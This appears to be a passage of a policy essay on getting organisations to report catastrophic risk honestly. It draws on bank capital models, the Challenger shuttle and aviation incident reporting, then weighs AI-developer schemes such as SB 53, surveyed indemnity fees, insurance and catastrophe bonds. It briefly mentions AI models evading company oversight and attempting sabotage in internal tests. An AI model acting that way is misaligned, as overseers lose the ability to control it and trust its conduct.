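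The credit models also had no specified penalty for poor performance like the rising multiplier for trading-risk models. In March 2026, American regulators proposed a single set of standard calculations for banks with at least $700 billion in assets, according to the law firm Orrick (2026). Mondaq's *US Banking Agencies Propose Sweeping Overhaul of Capital Framework* explains that banks would lose their own credit-risk models but could keep some for trading risk, where frequent data allow regulators to check them. On 1 December, the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalize its new capital rules, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

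### Optimism or strategy?

In January 1986 the Space Shuttle *Challenger* broke apart shortly after launch, killing its crew of seven. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission that investigated, wrote an appendix to its report titled *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He found that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle near 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it near 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could have launched a shuttle every day for 300 years and expected to lose one. By the time the programme ended in 2011, it had lost two shuttles in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

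The engineers did not all agree. For a failure caused by the main engines alone, Feynman collected these estimates:

| Source | Chance of failure per flight |
|---|---|
| Independent engineer advising NASA | 1 or 2 in 100 |
| Engineers at NASA's Marshall centre | 1 in 300 |
| Engineers at Rocketdyne, the manufacturer | 1 in 10,000 |
| NASA management | 1 in 100,000 |

The manufacturer's own engineers were over thirty times more optimistic than the engineers at Marshall, so the split wasn't only between engineers and managers.

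Feynman offers two explanations for the managers' figure. They may have wanted to assure the government of NASA's success to keep the agency funded, or they may have sincerely believed the figure because they communicated too little with their engineers. He doesn't choose between them.

His account of the booster rockets shows how sincere optimism can grow. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals on earlier flights. Tests suggested that a seal would fail only if the erosion went three times as deep as it had so far, and officials called this a safety factor of three. But the designers had not expected any erosion, so it was a sign that nobody fully understood the seals. Each safe return made the next launch easier to approve. Those 24 flights were weak evidence of safety, since even if each had a 1 in 100 risk of being lost, there was a 79% chance that all of them would return.

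A strategic reporter believes the risk is higher than they report, and should understate it more when they gain more by doing so, while a sincere optimist reports what they believe. The banking researchers could look for strategic reporting by checking whether banks' risk estimates fell as the banks' need for capital rose. That test isn't possible for the shuttle managers because they gave only one figure.

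Strategic misreporting and sincere optimism also need different remedies. A payment for accuracy gives a strategic reporter a reason to reveal what they know, but it gives a sincere optimist a reason to report the 1 in 100,000 they already believe, and perhaps to check it. Congress would have learned more about the shuttle's risk by asking the engineers at Marshall. An organisation can also combine the two problems by promoting people who sincerely hold reassuring views. Its official estimate then serves its interests even though nobody lies.

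### When owning up costs less

Some overseers have persuaded people to report safety problems against their apparent interest. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington flew into a mountain after its crew misunderstood a clearance, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly survived. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach the other airline.

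The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded with a national system for reporting such incidents. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences, so in 1976 NASA took over collecting the reports. NASA removes the names before sharing what it learns. Under the FAA's rules, a pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days normally avoids a fine or suspension, even if the FAA finds out in some other way. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. People in aviation have since sent in more than two million reports.

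In a 1994 model by the economists Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, which Begley and colleagues summarise, an offender reports a violation if the certain penalty for disclosing it is smaller than the penalty for hiding it multiplied by the chance of being caught. Suppose a pilot strays from the assigned altitude and thinks there is a one in five chance that the FAA will notice and impose a 60-day suspension. The expected loss from staying silent is 12 days of flying, while a report takes half an hour of paperwork. Earlier, we raised the fine for operators that hide a loss. The aviation system gets a similar effect by lowering the penalty for disclosure.

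The reports have helped investigators find confusing procedures and faulty equipment, though nobody knows exactly how many accidents they have prevented. They describe past events, and pilots aren't asked to estimate the probability of a crash. Because reporting is voluntary, the number of reports can't show how common an error is.

### How far AI operators resemble banks

Among AI operators, a company that runs many coding agents is most like a trading desk. It could report the number of failed migrations that it expects to exceed on only one day in 100, and an overseer could count how often it exceeds that number over 250 days. As with banks, the test would work badly if failures came in clusters. One faulty model update could push failures above the reported number every day for a week, and the overseer would have to decide whether to count that as one mistake or seven.

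The test would also require an agent's failures to be as visible as trading losses. A bank's accounts show each day's profit or loss, and auditors check those accounts for other reasons. An agent's operator may control the only record of what went wrong, and damage without obvious signs may never be recorded.

A developer's estimate of catastrophe has no daily outcomes to test it against. At one outcome a year, a developer would need 250 years to collect as many as a bank produces in one. Even for banks, the daily test covers only ordinary bad days. A limit can cover exactly 99% of days whether the worst loss is twice the limit or a hundred times the limit, so a bank or a developer could pass for years without showing anything about the losses that would destroy it.

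An AI developer's regulator, like a regulator checking banks' loan estimates, has few outcomes to check risk estimates against, but it also has fewer estimates to compare. Several banks had examined each borrower, whereas usually only one company knows an unreleased model well. Banks also had to estimate closely defined quantities, such as the chance that a borrower would default. AI developers have no comparable standard for estimating catastrophic risk, so they have more room to choose convenient assumptions.

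The banks' motive applies to AI developers more readily than the data on banks does. A developer that is running out of money, or expects a rival to release first, values approval today more than it fears a penalty in several years. If it behaves like the banks in 2008, its estimates will be least reliable when it is under the most pressure to release.

Reducing penalties for AI companies that report their own incidents could help overseers learn about them, provided that hiding an incident is risky. A customer whose database disappears will probably complain, so the operator gains by reporting first. But when a model attempts sabotage in an internal test, the only witnesses may be the developer's own staff. Unless they can safely report it themselves, the developer risks little by hiding the incident, so a promise of leniency gives it almost no reason to report it.

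## How could AI developers be induced to report risk honestly?

An overseer can't reward honesty or punish dishonesty unless developers make statements that could turn out to be false. Most of what they now publish about catastrophic risk is too vague to be proven false.

### Ratings without probabilities

Anthropic's assessments show how much a company can disclose without giving a probability. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a trial run for these assessments, described the risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

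The February 2026 assessment contains a few figures but doesn't give the original probability of a global catastrophe, which is the figure an overseer needs. Its example of a very large increase in danger is one that makes such a catastrophe at least 50% more likely. A 50% increase adds five percentage points if the original probability is 1 in 10, but only one chance in two million if it is one in a million. Anthropic also concluded that its work passes "a societal cost-benefit test", but nobody outside the company can check this without knowing how likely Anthropic thinks the harm is.

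Touzet and colleagues found that public risk estimates, including those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, mostly measure what AI models can do. A model's skill at finding software flaws is one input to a risk estimate, which also depends on who would use that skill, against which targets, and what would stop them.

It is also hard to tell whether a reviewer agrees with the company, because "low" has no agreed meaning. The February assessment rated the risk from automated research "very low". METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* said that the assessment did not adequately support its conclusion. METR's review of the August assessment, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

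### What the law requires

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk but not to quantify it. They must publish a safety framework and update it at least yearly. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the framework must cover risks from models that only employees use, including the risk that such a model evades the company's oversight. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) adds that developers must publish the results of their risk assessments when they release a model. They must also report to the state on the risks of internal use, normally every three months.

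The law bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But an analysis by the California State Assembly lists several late changes that weakened the bill. Legislators exempted false statements made in good faith and with reasonable grounds, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. They also made the reports on internal use confidential. The public can't request incident reports either, according to CalMatters (2025), although starting in 2027 a state agency will publish an account of incidents.

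SB 53 also bans false statements about whether a company follows its own framework, which gives companies a reason to promise little. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) relays a complaint by the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework that is weaker than its main safety policy and contains nothing binding on internal use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the company needed the flexibility. A draft federal bill that Anthropic circulated in 2026 would have overridden parts of state law, so California's rules may not last.

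Touzet and colleagues note that a European code of practice for general-purpose AI calls on its signatories to model systemic risks. The AI Act behind the code, as passed in 2024, allows fines of up to 3% of a provider's worldwide turnover, including for giving regulators misleading information. For a company with a turnover of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be $1.5 billion, which is 1,500 times California's maximum penalty but still small compared with the harm in question.

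### A loss too large to pay

Suppose a company worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected harm is $10 billion a year. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is only $100 million, or 1% of the harm. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. A $1 billion safety measure that halved the risk would save the world $5 billion on average but the company only $50 million, so the company has no financial reason to buy it.

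A larger company could pay for more of the damage. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that Anthropic's share sale valued it at $1.5 trillion, and a company worth that much could in principle pay 15% of the damage. But most of that value is future profit that investors expect, which a catastrophe would probably wipe out. The $81 billion that Anthropic raised would cover 0.8%.

The same limit applies to any penalty for a false report. If approval to release a model is worth more than $100 million to the $100 billion company, the company gains by understating the risk.

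In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work*, Trout (2025) gives other reasons why AI developers may take too little care. A company that expects the government to rescue it has even less to lose, and one racing for customers may put off safety research. Trout also mentions the winner's curse. If several companies honestly estimate the same danger, the one that underestimates it most is the most likely to go ahead.

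An overseer can avoid the judgment-proof problem by charging developers before anything goes wrong, while they still have money. But to set the charge, it needs a good estimate of the risk.

### A compulsory indemnity

*Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a government programme that would cover the damage from AI disasters. Developers would be solely liable for such disasters, whether or not they had been careless. Any developer training a model above a certain size would have to join and pay a fee for each training run. The programme would measure size in effective compute, the number of calculations used in training multiplied by a factor for the efficiency of the algorithms.

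A government agency would estimate how bad each kind of disaster would be, and a survey would supply the probabilities. If a training run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 trillion in damage, the fee is $10 billion. At 1 in 10,000, it is $1 billion. Developers pay even if nothing goes wrong, so they can't escape the cost by going bankrupt. Trout accepts that no government could compensate anyone for human extinction, so for that risk the fee works only as a tax.

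The survey would run regularly, perhaps every year, and its results would fix the scale of fees until the next one. Respondents might estimate how likely a model trained with a given amount of compute is to cause a particular disaster within a set time. Independent experts, government agencies and insurers would take part, and so would developers, because they know things that the others don't. Developers would have to complete the latest survey before training a new frontier model.

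The Bayesian Truth Serum, which rewards answers that turn out more common than respondents predicted, would pay for honesty. Since a developer also wants a low fee, Trout adds several safeguards:

- The agency makes the Truth Serum payments large enough to outweigh any saving on fees, or leaves each developer's answer out of the calculation of its own fee.
- Independent experts make up the vast majority of respondents.
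- Developers that collude pay heavy fines, and people who expose them receive a modest reward.
- Nobody taking part may poll the experts just before the survey, because the Truth Serum needs people to predict the answers from what they themselves know.

Trout would spend the fees on AI programmes in the public interest, including safety research. Developers would choose projects to support, and the government would top up their contributions using quadratic financing, a formula that adds the square roots of the contributions and squares the sum to set the project's total funding. A project would receive $16 million if four developers gave $1 million each, but $4 million if one developer gave the full $4 million. The formula therefore favours research that several companies find useful. A company could exploit it by splitting its contribution among false identities, so Trout would add checks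 against fraud.

### Testing the safeguards

Suppose 100 people and companies answer the survey, and the agency uses the average. A developer that reports zero instead of 1 in 1,000 lowers the average by 1 in 100,000, which takes $100 million off a $10 billion fee. The Truth Serum would have to make honesty worth more than that to each developer, for every training run it plans. The standard version's payments add up to zero, so other respondents would have to fund them. Academics could hardly afford to, so the government would need to pay developers on a separate scale. If the agency used the median instead, each developer would have less influence, and smaller payments would be enough.

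If a developer's own answer doesn't affect its fee, it gains nothing directly by understating risk. Trout compares the result to a prisoner's dilemma, in which developers would all save money if they all gave low answers, but each gains by giving a high one that raises its rivals' fees. This gives developers a reason to exaggerate, because an exaggerated answer raises those fees more than an honest one does. A handful of companies that answer the same survey every year could also learn to keep their answers low without ever discussing it, and a fine for collusion is hard to impose when there was no agreement.

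This safeguard also discards the estimate of the company that knows the model best. Suppose a developer discovers a flaw that raises the risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100. The correct fee rises from $10 billion to $100 billion. If the other 99 respondents still answer 1 in 1,000, the fee stays at $10 billion when the developer's answer is excluded. Including an honest answer from the developer would raise it only to $10.9 billion.

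The Truth Serum also gives the developer no reason to reveal the flaw. Like the peer and proxy scores described earlier, it can penalise a reporter for knowing something that the others don't. Suppose respondents predict that 10% of the group will choose "1 in 100", but only 5% do. That answer then scores ln(0.05/0.10), or −0.69, while "1 in 1,000" scores ln(0.95/0.90), or +0.05, so the developer loses by truthfully answering "1 in 100". An independent majority makes this worse because its members don't know about the flaw.

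Trout argues that the survey lets developers reveal what their secrets imply about risk without revealing the secrets. That would be an advantage, but a risk estimate without the evidence behind it gives the other respondents no reason to change their minds. Experts with confidential access to the developer's evidence could set a much better fee, although the developer might then choose which evidence to show them.

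The fee also depends on which experts are chosen. If two honest panels disagreed as much as the AI experts and specialist forecasters in the 2022 tournament described earlier, the fee would be about eight times as high with one as with the other. Developers would lobby over who sits on the panel, and the Truth Serum can't be used to determine which group is right.

Trout criticises the indemnity fees for American nuclear plants because they depended on a plant's maximum power, so operators could lower them only by building smaller plants. A fee based on effective compute would have much the same fault. To reward safer designs, the survey would have to ask about each developer's precautions separately, and few experts would know enough to answer those questions well.

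### Other ways to set a price

Several other schemes try to make developers pay for catastrophic risk, and each relies on a different person's estimate.

| Scheme | Whose estimate sets the price | What encourages honesty | Who loses if the estimate is too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indemnity with a survey | Experts and developers | Truth Serum payments | Taxpayers, then victims |
| Punitive damages for near misses | A judge or jury | Evidence that both sides can challenge | The public |
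| Compulsory insurance | The insurer's underwriters | The insurer's own money | The insurer, then victims |
| Industry mutual | The mutual's staff | Members pay for one another's accidents | The other members, then victims |
| Catastrophe bond | Investors | The investors' own money | Investors, then victims |

If the estimate is too high, developers and their customers pay too much under any of them, and useful models may never appear.

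In 2024, the law professor Gabriel Weil proposed that when a developer causes a harm it can afford to pay for, courts should add punitive damages for the uninsurable disaster that the same conduct could have caused. Suppose the carelessness behind the $100 billion company's 1 in 1,000 risk also causes a smaller accident one year in ten. Damages of $100 billion per accident would average $10 billion a year, equal to the expected harm from the catastrophe. But paying that would use up everything the company owns. If smaller accidents happened less often, no award that the company could pay would be enough.

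Trout objects that this use of punitive damages is unprecedented and may be unconstitutional, that smaller harms linked to a catastrophe may be hard to find, and that courts would estimate the link inconsistently. Developers might also decide that good lawyers are a better investment than safety. These problems are serious, but unlike a survey, a court can order a company to hand over documents. However, a company that expects a court to read its internal risk estimates has a reason not to write them down, and it gains even more than before by hiding a near miss.

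### Insurers and mutuals

Insurers must estimate risk before an accident and lose money if they charge too little. They can inspect a developer's systems, make cover depend on safety measures, and refuse to pay if the developer breaks the terms. But an insured company has less to lose from an accident, which economists call moral hazard. In a 2025 study, Trout examines when insurers' efforts outweigh this effect. Insurers have enforced safety codes and paid for safety research in some industries, but in others they have underpriced risks to win customers and even encouraged clients to hide information.

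An insurer's threat to refuse payment deters a developer from lying only if the payment would save the company. Suppose a developer must buy $50 billion of cover. It lies to convince the insurer that the risk is 1 in 10,000 instead of 1 in 1,000, which cuts the basic premium from $50 million to $5 million. If a $10 trillion catastrophe follows, the developer goes bankrupt whether or not the insurer pays. If the insurer discovers the lie and refuses to pay, the victims lose the $50 billion. A law could require the insurer to pay the victims even if the developer lied, which would give the insurer a strong reason to check the developer's claims before selling the policy.

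Trout thinks that compulsory insurance should cover only the catastrophic harms that ordinary policies exclude, because markets already punish companies for small failures and faulty products. A single specialised insurer would sell it, so no competitor could win business by underpricing. Trout would ban pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure. (Trout works for a firm in the AI insurance business, although it didn't fund the study.)

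Ideally, the specialised insurer would be a mutual, which its policyholders own. If four developers share losses equally and one causes a $20 billion accident, the other three pay $15 billion of it. They therefore want to know how dangerous its models are, and they understand the technology better than an ordinary insurer would. However, developers may be reluctant to let rivals inspect their work. All four would also gain if the mutual's estimates persuaded a regulator that the whole industry was safe, so a regulator should check those estimates before relying on them.

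The insurance that companies can buy today is much less developed. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) found that most insurers cover AI agents by accident, through cyber and liability policies whose premiums don't reflect the risk. Nearly half of surveyed underwriters at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their clients managed AI risk adequately, but in another survey only one business in five reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents. Insurers have started to exclude AI losses from their policies, which leaves businesses without cover.

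Past claims are a poor guide to setting premiums because the length of task that agents can complete doubles about every four months. Trout and colleagues recommend basing premiums partly on tests of the agents. This looks promising for the coding agent, since an insurer could run it on hundreds of test databases and wouldn't have to trust the operator's figure. Correlated losses are harder to deal with because more than 80% of deployments depend on models from three providers, so one fault could produce claims from thousands of clients at once.

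They expect that companies could buy billions of dollars of AI insurance by 2030 if insurers cooperate. Even $10 billion would be a thousandth of the loss in our example. They suggest a mutual insurer for model developers, government support and catastrophe bonds for the worst disasters.

### Catastrophe bonds

Investors in a catastrophe bond put up money and earn interest, but they lose the money if a defined disaster happens. The extra interest they demand reflects their estimate of the risk. If they estimate the risk at 1 in 1,000 a year, they expect to lose 0.1% of their money annually, and at 1 in 10,000 they expect to lose 0.01%. That difference of 0.09 percentage points could easily be too small to distinguish from the premium that investors charge for an unfamiliar risk, so the bond's price may not show which estimate they hold.

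Investors also depend on the developer for information, and a developer that pays the interest would like them to think the risk is low. The price is uninformative about extinction risk, because an investor who ignored that risk would never do worse than one who priced it correctly.

Defining the disaster is also difficult. A simple trigger, such as the number of hours a service is down, lets the bond pay out quickly, but it may not match the damage. Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025), in *AI Governance through Markets*, give the example of the CrowdStrike incident, in which a faulty software update crashed computers around the world.

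### Checking the evidence behind a number

An auditor can rarely show that a risk reported as 1 in 10,000 is really 1 in 1,000, but can show that a company left out a failed test. For example, the February assessment overlooked Anthropic's contractor platforms. An auditor could have asked for a list of everywhere people used the models, compared it with the records from the safety filters, and noticed that one system had no records.

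Outside reviewers now see more than they did, but they can't always share it. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic provided a large amount of internal data, then redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could publish its overall conclusions and disclose that redactions had affected the evidence, so readers know that something is missing but have to trust METR about what it implies. A regulator with the power to read the full version in confidence could judge the evidence for itself.

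Anthropic also chooses its own reviewers. Anthropic says that since April 2026 its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which it created to help keep the company to its mission, has had to approve that choice and has been able to request a review itself. The Next Web reported that the trust had not requested one by the time of the August assessment. Reviewers who hope for repeat work have some reason to be lenient, and a regulator could remove that incentive by assigning reviewers and paying them from a fee on all developers.

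Employees may have seen a failed test that auditors may not know to ask about. According to the law firm Latham & Watkins, SB 53 requires developers to set up channels for whistleblowers, forbids retaliation against them, and lets employees enforce their rights in court. But legislators removed contractors from this protection. That looks like a mistake, because contractors can see problems that the company's own staff miss. In April 2026, according to The Next Web, an outside tip led Anthropic to discover that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to use models without permission, including one of the company's most capable.

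The penalties are also too small to deter a developer from lying. If approval is worth $1 billion, a $1 million fine takes away a thousandth of the gain, even if the state is certain to catch the lie. A whistleblower who received 30% of that fine would get $300,000, which may not make up for a lost career in a well-paid industry.

Larger fines would help only if someone could prove that a company lied. A prosecutor could not easily show that a risk estimate of "low" was false, and the good-faith exemption protects a company whose staff never looked for the problem. Harsher penalties for omissions can also lead companies to list many dangers instead of estimating the risk. According to the Associated Press' *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI* (2026), Anthropic warned in its prospectus that its models might develop too quickly for it to put adequate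 safety measures in place. Investors learn from this warning that the danger exists, but not how likely it is.

One remedy is to make a named person answer for the estimate. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that time pressure and AI-written documents can produce a convincing safety case (a structured argument that a system is safe) that nobody in charge understands. They propose that whoever approves a system write down why their understanding is sufficient and what they don't understand. Signing such a statement would make it harder for an executive to claim ignorance later. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues devised tests of that understanding but haven't yet tried them on real decision makers.

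A regulator could also require each member of the developer's risk team to write down their own estimate of the risk, in a sealed record, before the company settles on a figure. If most of the team wrote 1 in 100 and the company reported 1 in 10,000, an investigator could ask about the discrepancy. The company might fill the team with optimists, whose sealed estimates would then match the official figure. If it instead told the team what to write, a whistleblower could report the instruction.
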